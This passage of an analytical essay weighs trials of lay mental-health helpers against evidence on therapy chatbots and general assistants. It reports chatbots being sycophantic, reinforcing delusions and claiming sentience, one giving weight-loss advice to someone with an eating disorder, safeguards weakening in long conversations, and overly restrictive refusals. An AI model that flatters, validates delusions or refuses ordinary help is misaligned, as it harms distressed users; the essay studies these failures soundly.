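| Othman and colleagues | 6 | 0.28 (0.09 to 0.46) | 61% |

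Most of these trials compared lay help with usual care, a waiting list or no treatment. An effect of 0.49 in such a trial means that people who received lay help did about half a standard deviation better than the comparison group. This is evidence against the claim that only licensed people can help, but it doesn't show how lay helpers compare with professionals.

The highest of the three estimates is probably too high. In 11 of Connolly and colleagues' 19 studies, the control group was on a waiting list, which tends to make any treatment look good. Three studies tested thought field therapy, in which people tap on parts of their body while thinking about what upsets them. The counsellors trained for two days and gave each person a single session. One member of the review team had worked on two of the pooled studies, though she took no part in assessing them.

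The lowest estimate has different problems. Othman and colleagues judged all six trials at high risk of bias and rated the certainty of the result very low. The effect averaged 0.39 in the two trials whose comparison group received enhanced usual care, and 0.21, which was not statistically significant, in the four that used an alternative such as psychoeducation, friendly visits or mindfulness. One possible reason for the smaller effect is that friendly visits also help, in which case part of what lay counsellors provide is regular company.

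Location may also matter. The three trials with moderate effects took place in India, Pakistan and Indonesia, while the three in the United States and Hong Kong found little or no effect. Trials in the richer places also used phone or video, and the American participants had few symptoms to begin with, so the reason for the contrast is unclear. It is still a reason to be cautious about applying results from Harare or rural Pakistan to an American who can see a doctor.

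Five of the six trials in Othman and colleagues' review also counted adverse events. In the Indian trial, 4% of participants in each group had a serious event such as a death, a suicide attempt or an unplanned hospital admission. In the Pakistani trial, adverse events affected 15% of women with a lay helper and 16% of those without one. None of the five found evidence that the counselling had caused serious harm. These counts would miss less visible harms, such as the effects of following bad advice about a marriage, and the helpers in these trials were trained and supervised. But the results don't support the idea that unlicensed help is generally dangerous.

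### SUMMIT: nurses, midwives and doulas against therapists

A large trial, SUMMIT, finally compared the two kinds of helper directly. *Task-sharing and telemedicine delivery of psychotherapy to treat perinatal depression* (Singla, Silver and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The trial enrolled 1,230 adults with symptoms of depression in Toronto, Chicago and North Carolina, all of whom were pregnant or had given birth within about the previous seven months.

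The researchers randomly assigned participants to a specialist or a nonspecialist, and to sessions by video or in person. The nonspecialist groups had 472 people by video and 145 in person, and the specialist groups had 469 by video and 144 in person. The video groups were larger because in-person sessions stopped during the pandemic. The researchers offered everyone the same six to eight weekly sessions of behavioural activation.

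The specialists were psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers with at least five years' experience giving therapy. The nonspecialists were nurses, midwives and doulas (companions who support women through pregnancy and birth), and none had formal mental health training.

Depression scores could range from 0 to 30, with higher scores meaning worse symptoms. Both groups averaged just under 16 at the start. Three months later, the average was 9.27 for people who had seen a nonspecialist and 8.91 for those who had seen a specialist, a gap of 0.36 points.

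SUMMIT was a noninferiority trial with a margin of 10% of the specialists' average score, or 0.89 points. The one-sided 95% confidence interval for the nonspecialists' shortfall reached 0.86, so they narrowly passed. The upper end of the more common two-sided interval would have been about 0.96, slightly outside the margin.

The margin was unusually strict, at about 0.18 standard deviations, so the narrow pass matters less than it might seem. Singla and colleagues note that other psychotherapy trials typically use margins of 24% to 60%. They estimate that the smallest difference patients would care about on this scale is around four points, or 1.4 at the low end. Even a shortfall of 0.96 points would be smaller than the low estimate. The Cochrane review's interval allowed for a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, while SUMMIT's allows for about half as much.

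Anxiety scores were also similar (6.44 with nonspecialists and 6.36 with specialists), and so were satisfaction and clients' ratings of the relationship. At the start, 61% of participants said they would prefer a specialist and only 2% a nonspecialist. The helpers introduced themselves only as treatment providers, so reputation probably had little effect on the results. Video sessions were noninferior to meeting in person, with average depression scores of 9.15 by video and 8.92 in person.

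Preparation and supervision were part of what the trial tested. Specialists and nonspecialists attended the same training workshop, then each treated up to two people under supervision during an eight-week internship. Only those the trainers judged competent went on to the trial. The nonspecialists then got more support, with regular supervision from an expert clinician and monthly sessions in which they worked together to rate recordings of their treatment sessions. Specialists supervised one another and could consult the expert when they wanted to. The nonspecialists followed the treatment manual more closely than the specialists did.

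SUMMIT therefore shows that selected health workers with close supervision can match experienced therapists with less supervision, when both use a simple treatment with a manual. It doesn't show what the same nurses would achieve without that supervision. The trial also had no untreated group, so the evidence that both groups benefited comes mainly from earlier trials of behavioural activation. Singla and colleagues point out that the 111 people who attended no sessions scored about two points worse than the rest, but people who skip treatment may differ in other ways. Participants were also unusually well educated, with 70% holding a university degree.

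### Suicidal thoughts and the limits that programmes set

Participants in SUMMIT answered a weekly question about whether they had thought of harming themselves. In *Behavioral Activation for Perinatal Suicide Ideation*, Kaliush, Molina and colleagues analysed the answers of 1,117 people who had attended at least one session. Nearly a quarter of them (264) reported such thoughts at some point during treatment. When someone did, their helper, specialist or not, asked a standard set of questions about suicidal thoughts, intent and plans.

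The odds of reporting thoughts of self-harm fell by 25% with each session, and Kaliush and colleagues found no difference between the two kinds of helper. The odds with one kind of helper were 0.79 times those with the other, but the confidence interval ran from 0.35 to 1.80, so a considerable difference in either direction is possible. There was no untreated group, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to treatment.

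Kaliush and colleagues also report that the odds of reporting thoughts of self-harm were 80% lower at three months than during treatment. This figure seems to compare a single answer with the chance of reporting such thoughts in any of six to eight weekly answers. If 5% of people had these thoughts in any given week, and the weeks were independent, about 30% would report them at least once over seven weeks. Only 5% would report them at a single later check, even if nothing had changed. The real distortion would be smaller because thoughts of self-harm tend to persist from week to week, but the 25% fall per session is still the safer figure.

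The results apply only to people who were eligible to enrol. Lay counselling programmes commonly refer some people to professional care instead of treating them. The table compares the Friendship Bench and SUMMIT with a trial in rural Nepal by Markkula and colleagues, in which counselling by people with six months' training worked much better than enhanced usual care.

| Programme | Main reasons for exclusion | When a professional became involved |
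|---|---|---|
| Friendship Bench | Suicidal intent, psychosis, dementia, intoxication, current psychiatric care | Suicidal thoughts, or a worse score after three sessions |
| Counselling in Nepal | Suicidality, psychotic symptoms | When counsellors wanted advice on a difficult case |
| SUMMIT | Suicidal intent, psychosis, mania, substance misuse, ongoing psychotherapy | A psychiatrist and others reviewed cases of active suicidal intent |

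The Friendship Bench and SUMMIT trials excluded people with suicidal intent but not those who only had suicidal thoughts. About 13% of participants in the Harare trial had suicidal thoughts when they enrolled. According to *Lay-delivered talk therapies for adults affected by humanitarian crises*, a later analysis found that these participants benefited about as much as the others. In both programmes, people who mentioned suicidal thoughts could keep talking with a lay helper, while someone with more training assessed the danger or was available to do so. This is closer to how crisis lines work than to a rule that ends the conversation at the first mention of suicide.

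The Nepal trial used a much broader test, asking people whether they often thought a lot about death, including other people's. It excluded seven people for psychotic symptoms and nobody for suicidality. We know very little about how lay counsellors would do with people who intend to kill themselves or have psychosis, because these trials sent such people elsewhere.

### When software carries the therapy

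In *SUMMIT* and the Friendship Bench, the lay helper had to learn the treatment. *Technology-assisted cognitive-behavioral therapy for perinatal depression delivered by lived-experience peers* (Rahman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tested a programme in which software presented most of it. The helpers were local women in rural Pakistan who had experienced motherhood and its difficulties but had never worked in health care. They visited pregnant women with depression at home, bringing a tablet with an app. In the app, animated characters, including therapists and other women from the community, presented exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy through stories, so the helpers could concentrate on empathy and encouragement.

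The comparison group received the World Health Organization's Thinking Healthy Programme, in which experienced community health workers give the therapy themselves. In an earlier trial of that programme, 77% of women recovered from depression, against 47% with enhanced usual care. The new trial randomly assigned 70 village clusters, with 980 women, to one of the two versions.

Three months after the birth, 92.3% of the women visited by a peer with the app no longer met the criteria for depression, compared with 83.5% of those visited by a health worker. The researchers would have accepted a rate up to 10 percentage points lower in the peer group, but it was 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 4.3 to 13.6). By six months the gap had shrunk to between two and three points and was no longer statistically significant. Peers with the app seem to have done at least as well as health workers,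 and the women they visited perhaps recovered sooner.

This trial did not include clinicians, so it can be compared with therapist-led care only indirectly, through other trials, and doesn't show that peers with an app can match therapists. It also had no group that received only the app or only the visits. The stories may account for most of the benefit, or the women may have mainly valued the visits. The result does show that a helper can succeed without mastering the therapy, provided that the client receives it in some other way. The app supplied prepared material and a person was always in the room, so the trial is only indirect evidence about a chatbot that has to provide both the technique and the warmth.

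### Why lay helpers can do as well

One explanation is that the treatments use techniques simple enough to learn quickly, such as planning a walk with a friend or breaking a money problem into steps. But if correct technique were the main cause of improvement, helpers who followed the manual more closely should have had better results. In SUMMIT, closeness to the manual had no detectable relation to clients' symptoms at three months. This is weak evidence, since all the helpers in the trial had already shown that they could deliver the treatment competently.

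Another explanation is that much of the benefit comes from common factors, which are features that different therapies share, such as a trusting relationship, a believable account of what is wrong and a reason to hope. Singla's 2017 review, as Markkula and colleagues report it, gives this idea some support. It found that the elements most strongly associated with success in lay-delivered treatments were interpersonal, emotional and general ways of engaging the client.

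More direct support comes from the successor to the Vanderbilt experiment, *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status* (Anderson, Crowley and colleagues, 2015). Clients' improvement depended on their helper's interpersonal skill and not on clinical training. Anderson and colleagues measured that skill partly through the student helpers' spoken answers to eight filmed scenes. In one, an angry client tells the therapist that therapy can't help, and in another, a client withdraws and doesn't know what to talk about. Two psychologists rated the answers for ten qualities, including warmth, accurate empathy, fluency, persuasiveness and hopefulness.

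The 23 chosen helpers saw 45 distressed undergraduates, while another 20 received no help. Clients of the socially skilled helpers improved more than clients of the less skilled on general symptoms, overall functioning and problems with other people. Clients of the less skilled helpers improved clearly more than the students who received no help on only two of seven measures.

Skill may also have affected whether clients stayed. Of the seven clients who dropped out early, six had a less skilled helper, and five had an untrained helper. These numbers are tiny, but the difference by training fits the older finding that people are more likely to leave lay helpers early.

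The trial had 21 clients seeing clinical students and 24 seeing the others, so it could have missed a benefit of training of up to about 0.6 standard deviations. The design also made an effect of interpersonal skill easier to detect than an effect of training. The helpers had scored in the top or bottom quarter on a social skills questionnaire, so they differed much more in skill than in training. Skill would probably predict outcomes less strongly among ordinary helpers, most of whom fall nearer the middle.

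An untrained student could also work with these clients fairly safely. They had not sought treatment, and the researchers had screened out those at risk of suicide or with severe substance dependence. The lead researcher reviewed every session for signs of danger. As in the larger trials, professionals decided whom the lay helpers would see and monitored their work.

If interpersonal skill matters this much, some of the benefit usually credited to training may come from how helpers are selected. Several programmes in Connolly and colleagues' review chose their counsellors through role plays that tested social skills. In SUMMIT, the 67 helpers had been selected, trained and put through a supervised internship. Differences between them accounted for about 2% of the variation in clients' depression scores, though the true share could be as high as 8%. Anderson and colleagues cite an earlier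 estimate of 6% to 9% for therapists in general. A client of a carefully run lay programme may therefore face less risk of getting a poor helper than someone who picks a licensed therapist from a directory.

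## Chatbots as helpers and what carries over from lay helper research

There is good evidence that people without a licence can help others in distress, but it comes mostly from lay helpers whom a programme had selected, trained and supervised. One can argue by analogy that an AI assistant should be able to help too, because it resembles an unlicensed helper. This argument works only if the assistant also has whatever made those lay helpers effective, or can do without it.

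It also matters which kind of lay helper the assistant is supposed to resemble. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* suggests that chatbots might need much less regulation and human oversight if they mainly act as friends or companions, though worries about safety and effectiveness would remain. Nobody supervises a friend, but the trials in Harare and Toronto did not test friends, so someone who defends assistants by comparing them to friends can't also cite those trials' results as support.

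### Conditions that lay programmes meet

Lay programmes choose their helpers. For *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 students as peer counsellors for three months and kept only the ten who met their standard. A developer also tests a model before releasing it, but every user then gets the same model. This removes the risk of being assigned a worse counsellor than other users, but it also means a fault in the model can affect everyone.

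AI assistants do well on the skill that such selection tests for, at least in writing. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared language models' advice with the top-voted answers on Reddit, where anyone can reply. They ranked the models' advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. The models therefore compared well with untrained people, but the study doesn't show how they respond to someone who gets angry or withdraws, as in the filmed scenes that Anderson and colleagues used to test helpers.

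Lay counsellors and AI assistants differ in the breadth and aim of their training. A Friendship Bench counsellor trains for nine days in one way of helping. An assistant has learned from far more text about therapy than any counsellor could read, but it has also been trained to do unrelated tasks such as writing code and planning holidays. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, point out that developers typically train models to win people's approval in brief, isolated conversations, although people use them for months.

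Many lay counsellors also follow a manual. An assistant could do the same if its instructions contained one, but by default the user decides what to talk about and when to stop, and there is no next session. This may not matter very much, since in SUMMIT how closely helpers followed the manual had no detectable relation to their clients' outcomes.

The lack of supervision is probably more serious, since nearly every successful lay programme included supervisors. Normally nobody reads an assistant's conversation in time to correct it. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents*, tried something close to live supervision. Four psychologists checked each AI reply before it went to an actor playing a stressed student. They often approved replies to calm or moderately stressed messages unchanged. They found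 replies to highly stressed messages vague, robotic or lacking in empathy, and frequently edited or rewrote them. The study was very small, but it suggests that supervision matters most when the user is most distressed.

Many human volunteers lack supervision too. Sim and Choo (2025), in *I Said Things I Needed to Hear Myself*, cite research in which helplines gave only brief training and peer supporters often had no regular way to get guidance. These volunteers are a closer comparison for an AI assistant than the counsellors in a published trial, but we know much less about how well they do.

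Another large difference is that trials of lay counsellors generally screened out people with suicidal intent or psychosis, whereas a general-purpose assistant responds to anyone who opens it and has only the information they choose to write. The trials therefore provide little evidence about users in these groups.

Memory seems less important. Counsellors remember earlier sessions, and some assistants can now draw on earlier conversations, but crisis line volunteers usually know nothing about the caller. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave half their participants a model that could see their chat history, and this made no difference to their emotional or social health after four weeks. Records may still matter for safety, because the Friendship Bench's rule of referring clients whose symptoms had worsened requires a record of their first score.

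In an emergency, a lay counsellor can fetch a supervisor, and a crisis line can send an ambulance. A chatbot can usually only display a phone number, and it cannot check whether the person called.

A lay counsellor answers to a supervisor who knows about the case. If the counsellor gives dangerous advice, the supervisor can contact the client and retrain or dismiss the counsellor. A chatbot's developer can correct the model for all its users at once, which no lay programme can do with its volunteers, but the developer may never find out who received the bad advice.

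An assistant therefore resembles a lay helper much more in what it writes than in the arrangements around it. Chatbot trials can show whether an assistant helps people without those arrangements, but many trials have included some of them.

### From scripted bots to Therabot

The first mental health chatbots followed human-written scripts. In the earliest randomised trial, from 2017, students who used Woebot for two weeks became less depressed than students who received only information. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* puts the effect size at about 0.44 and reports no significant difference in anxiety.

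Later studies of chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy show much the same pattern. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a meta-analysis, found an average effect of 0.40 on depression across ten studies (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62), but only 0.03 on anxiety across eight studies.

Generative chatbots compose each reply as they go, so designers cannot check every sentence beforehand. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, which pooled studies of adolescents and young adults, found clear benefits for depression from scripted and other older chatbots. Its estimate of the benefit from generative chatbots was potentially large but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

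Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College had been developing since 2019, was the first generative therapy chatbot tested in a clinical trial. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, enrolled 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 participants Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, and that concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder.

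These percentages compare people's scores with their own earlier ones, and people on the waiting list also improved. After eight weeks, depression scores fell by 7.93 points with Therabot and 4.22 points without it, so about half of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. The remaining 3.7 points are still a worthwhile benefit. The trial had no therapist group, so it doesn't support senior researcher Nicholas Jacobson's comparison of the results to those of outpatient therapy.

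Staff also supervised Therabot. Heinz and colleagues report that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, or about once for every four users. When the software detected a risk, it showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. Michael Heinz, the lead researcher, told Dartmouth that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. The trial is good evidence for a specialised chatbot monitored by clinicians, which is roughly how the best lay programmes work, with human helpers instead of a chatbot.

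### Trials of ordinary assistants

People in distress mostly turn to general-purpose assistants, and researchers have only recently begun to test these. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) asked 60 adults to talk to ChatGPT three times a week for three weeks about whatever was bothering them. Another 44 used a therapy app called ChatMind, and 43 received nothing. Depression scores fell by 0.44 standard deviations more with ChatGPT, and 0.47 more with ChatMind, than in the group that received nothing.

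The ChatGPT result is promising but fragile. The comparison was exploratory, and the difference on a second depression questionnaire was only 0.12. Neither anxiety nor wellbeing improved significantly. The two chatbots did about equally well, but the groups were so small that the study could have missed a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction.

A larger trial does suggest that specialised training matters. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 501 Mandarin-speaking adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety to 28 days of Nancy (a chatbot built for counselling), ChatGPT, an educational e-book or a waiting list. Nancy's users improved more than each of the other groups. The abstract gives only comparisons with Nancy, but subtracting one comparison from another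 shows roughly how each option did against the waiting list. Negative numbers mean fewer symptoms.

| Compared with the waiting list | Depression (points out of 27) | Anxiety (points out of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Nancy | −2.95 | −1.90 |
| ChatGPT | −0.82 | −0.32 |
| E-book | +2.86 | +1.45 |

On these figures, ChatGPT's advantage over waiting was less than 0.2 standard deviations for depression and close to nothing for anxiety. The e-book row shows people almost three points more depressed than those who waited, which is an odd result for a book about mental health. Something other than the help, perhaps disappointment at getting the book, may have influenced the scores, and it could have affected the other groups too. Users rated Nancy and ChatGPT almost equally empathetic, so any real difference between them probably came from technique rather than warmth.

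Two large British trials compared emotional conversations with other conversations rather than with no conversation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 adults had one 20-minute chat with GPT-4o, a popular ChatGPT model at the time. Some discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their wellbeing was no better than the control group's.

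In the other trial, Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about emotional and personal matters or about British politics. The emotional group ended with very slightly worse emotional health than the political group (0.06 standard deviations). But the emotional group did about as well as a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, so Kirk and colleagues suspect a missed opportunity rather than direct harm.

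Both trials recruited from the general public, and many participants had little distress to relieve. Someone who has just been through a breakup might benefit more. The trials do show that people's immediate reactions are a poor guide. In the first session, participants found emotional conversations more likeable and engaging than political ones, but both advantages shrank over the month, and ratings of helpfulness fell even faster.

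### Trials against human helpers

Huang and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a chatbot and lay helpers. They assigned 90 anxious young adults in China to a chatbot, a student peer counsellor or no help. Both helped groups received eight hours of support by text over four weeks. The researchers told everyone in these two groups that they were talking to an AI, so a preference for human company could not explain the results.

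Anxiety fell by 3.57 points with the peer counsellors and 1.94 with the chatbot. In the main analysis, neither group did significantly better than people who got no help, but among people who completed the study, those who had a peer counsellor did. The peer counsellors' clients also reported clearly more benefit than the chatbot's users (63.7 against 54.0 on a scale from 15 to 75).

With 30 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect of either the chatbot or the peer counsellors. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so a current model would probably do better. The peer counsellors were also at a disadvantage because they had to imitate an AI and reply by typing. They had a supervisor with over ten years' experience, and the research team monitored every chatbot conversation.

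The chatbot did better in a much larger trial. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to a platform called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, the Kai group's anxiety scores were 2.17 points lower than the therapy group's and 2.15 points lower than the waiting-list group's. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that three months later, Kai's users were still less anxious than both other groups.

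These two differences are almost identical, so group therapy reduced anxiety no more than waiting did. Kai's advantage over group therapy in this trial therefore doesn't show that it would beat an effective human treatment. Its advantage over the waiting list is more informative. Researcher allegiance may also have affected the results, since HCPLive identifies the lead researcher, Anat Shoshani, as chief psychologist at the company behind Kai. According to the trial's news release, Kai has a human support team on call at all hours, which the software alerts when it detects acute distress.

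Other studies have measured the quality of sessions. Limbic's *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* describes a study in which 227 people had a session with a general-purpose model, the same model with Limbic's clinical software added, or a licensed therapist. Clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing which was which. Limbic says its software allowed AI to match and exceed the highest levels of therapeutic performance. But good technique does not guarantee that clients get better. In a separate trial with 540 adults, *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) compared Limbic's therapy app with ordinary workbooks. People used the app much more, but symptoms improved about equally in both groups.

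These trials largely excluded the people one would worry about most. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. Huang and colleagues excluded people who had ever received a psychiatric diagnosis, and those with a major depressive episode or suicide attempt in the previous month. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, which appears to analyse the same trial of Kai, lists severe psychiatric disorders and ongoing psychotherapy among its exclusion criteria. The participants therefore resemble the clients in older lay helper research, who typically had mild to moderate problems.

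The direct evidence suggests that chatbots can modestly reduce depression in such people over a few weeks. This evidence is stronger for specialised systems with human backup than for general-purpose assistants, and it is too limited to show whether either matches a good lay counsellor.

### How clinicians judge lay support

Researchers often ask clinicians to judge a chatbot's replies. *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025) found that clinicians also criticise human lay helpers. In the study, 12 trained peer supporters in Singapore each chatted for about half an hour with a distressed client simulated by GPT-4o. The software also suggested replies, which the supporters could use, change or ignore. Six professionals (four counsellors, a clinical psychologist and a medical social worker) then each reviewed recordings of two conversations.

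The peer supporters thought they had avoided giving advice. The professionals thought many had given it too early, before they understood the problem, and had assumed feelings the client had not expressed. They also saw missed signs of danger, such as when the client told one supporter about wanting to "escape from all these" and the supporter did not explore what that meant. The professionals considered 10 of the 12 conversations too demanding for someone in distress, because of long messages, abstract wording or several questions at once.

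This doesn't show that the professionals were right about what helps. The client was a program, so nobody could measure whether it felt better, and some professionals found it unrealistically easy to calm. Only one professional reviewed each conversation, and the professionals were not always consistent. One praised a supporter for writing "I totally get how you're feeling", while the group's general advice was to avoid phrases like "I understand". They also accepted things from peers that they would not expect from a counsellor, such as informal reassurance and brief mentions of the supporter's own life.

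Failing a clinical standard doesn't show that an assistant is worse than a human lay helper, because trained volunteers fail it too. A fair test would have clinicians rate both without knowing which was which. But failing to ask about a possible wish to die is a serious fault in any helper, and monitoring of crisis lines found that it was common among human helpers.

### Tessa

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, closed a helpline that had run for more than 20 years. A few paid staff and up to about 200 volunteers had answered it. NPR reported that the staff learned of the decision soon after voting to form a union. The charity's managers said more people in crisis were contacting the helpline, and that volunteers without crisis training should not carry that responsibility. The charity planned to offer a chatbot called Tessa.

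Researchers designed the chatbot Tessa to deliver a scripted course on body image, not to replace an open conversation with someone who was already ill. In a randomised trial with about 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, this course modestly reduced their concerns about weight and shape.

In late May, shortly before the helpline was due to close, the activist Sharon Maxwell, who had had an eating disorder, wrote that Tessa had advised her to count calories and lose weight. This advice is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The charity took Tessa offline within days. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added a generative AI feature to answer questions. The charity said it had not known about or approved the change, while Cass said the contract covered it.

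Tessa lost several of the conditions that make lay programmes work. People were using a different version from the one researchers had tested, its users included people it wasn't designed for, and the charity was removing the volunteers who could have taken over a conversation. Changing the manual without telling the supervisors could be expected to cause trouble in any lay programme. However, this is a single case, and nobody knows how many people received such advice or how often the volunteers had made mistakes.

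### Excessive agreement and delusions

Human helpers can flatter people too, but assistants seem to do it more. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes work by Cheng and colleagues in which models' advice was more sycophantic than people's. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng and colleagues, reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

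Sycophancy is worrying because users can't be relied on to notice it, and their approval may reward it during training. Even experts may not penalise it much, since those in *When AI Gives Advice* rated GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy. Someone who has just had a breakup may welcome hearing that their partner was entirely to blame, and lose the chance of an apology that would have done them more good.

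Long use also carries a risk of dependence. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of their participants as wanting the AI more over the month while liking it less, which is a possible sign of dependence. They estimated that for every 23 people who discussed emotions instead of politics, one more person showed this pattern. A lay counsellor's client could also become dependent, but having only six weekly sessions limits how dependent they can become.

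Reinforcing delusions is the most serious form of excessive agreement. Suppose someone writes that a neighbour's lights are sending them signals, and the assistant helps decode the pattern. The model bases each later reply on the earlier conversation, including the false belief. After a few hours, the person has pages of apparent confirmation. A volunteer would get tired or alarmed and tell a supervisor.

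*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) examined more than 390,000 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. About 15% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in about 21% of their messages. Claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. Because the researchers chose people who reported harm, the study helps explain how these conversations go wrong but not how often they do.

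OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million users, that would be 560,000 people a week. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't measure harm caused by ChatGPT. But it means that an assistant regularly talks with people whom nearly every lay counselling trial would have referred elsewhere.

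The chatbot trials are far too small to rule out rare harms of this kind. ReachMD notes that the Kai trial had no serious adverse events, but only 336 people used the chatbot. If one user in 1,000 had a serious reaction, a trial of that size would have about a 70% chance of including no such case. The same rate among 800 million users would affect 800,000 people.

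## How AI assistants have answered distress, and what refusal does

An assistant that refused to discuss distress would have fewer chances to reinforce a delusion or flatter someone after a breakup. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT is the most popular assistant, has nevertheless trained its models to acknowledge distress and suggest help. The company became stricter in 2025, when families began to sue, and has since put more effort into spotting danger and alerting people who know the user.

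### OpenAI's rules, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). If someone writes that they want to hurt themselves, ChatGPT should acknowledge the feeling and direct them to help, such as the 988 Lifeline in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. The policy allows ChatGPT to continue the conversation, but a sentence of sympathy followed by a phone number may feel much like a blanket refusal to the person writing.

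OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which presented a first draft of general rules for the company's models, gave similar guidance on medical and other sensitive advice. It said a model should inform the user without giving regulated advice, keep any disclaimer short and recommend a professional where appropriate. In one example, a user gets dizzy on standing up. The preferred reply explains common causes and when to see a doctor, while the rejected reply states a diagnosis. The page has no example about mental health, but the same approach would let an assistant suggest ways to sleep after a breakup without diagnosing depression.

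On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that spring, sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the suit as the first of its kind against the company. The same day, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply.

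The strictest rules were for teenagers. OpenAI said it would direct users it identified as under 18 to a separate version of ChatGPT. The Brew News reported that this version would not respond to prompts about suicide or self-harm, even in fiction, and that the company would try to alert parents. CBS News' *OpenAI says it is rolling out new safety measures for ChatGPT users* adds that OpenAI might involve the police in rare cases of acute distress. In August, OpenAI had said that it was not reporting self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. It had therefore moved towards rescue without consent for teenagers, a practice crisis lines disagree about.

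In a post of 14 October 2025, which HODL FM quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, and acknowledged that this made it less useful to many people without mental health problems.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 clinicians helped with the update, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's. In one example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model's reply says plainly that no aircraft can do this, offers exercises to calm the panic and suggests talking to a friend, a doctor or the 988 Lifeline. It also offers to keep talking and asks what feels most frightening.

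OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 1.2 million people a week out of 800 million users. The table shows how the updated model did on deliberately difficult conversations. For the second and third columns, an automatic grader judged whether replies complied with OpenAI's guidelines. For the last, clinicians compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o.

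| Topic | GPT-5 before the update | GPT-5 after the update | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The clinicians' comparison is probably more informative, because a developer can train a model to satisfy a written guideline without making its replies much better for the person reading them. But the clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were desirable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. The clinicians therefore share some standards, but they don't agree enough for a developer to simply copy their judgment.

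Currier (2025), in *Has OpenAI really made ChatGPT better for users with mental health problems?*, cites a Guardian test in which the updated model gave alarming replies to several prompts suggesting suicidal thoughts. A few prompts can't show how often this happens, but if even one in 100 of the 1.2 million people received a dangerous reply, that would be 12,000 people a week.

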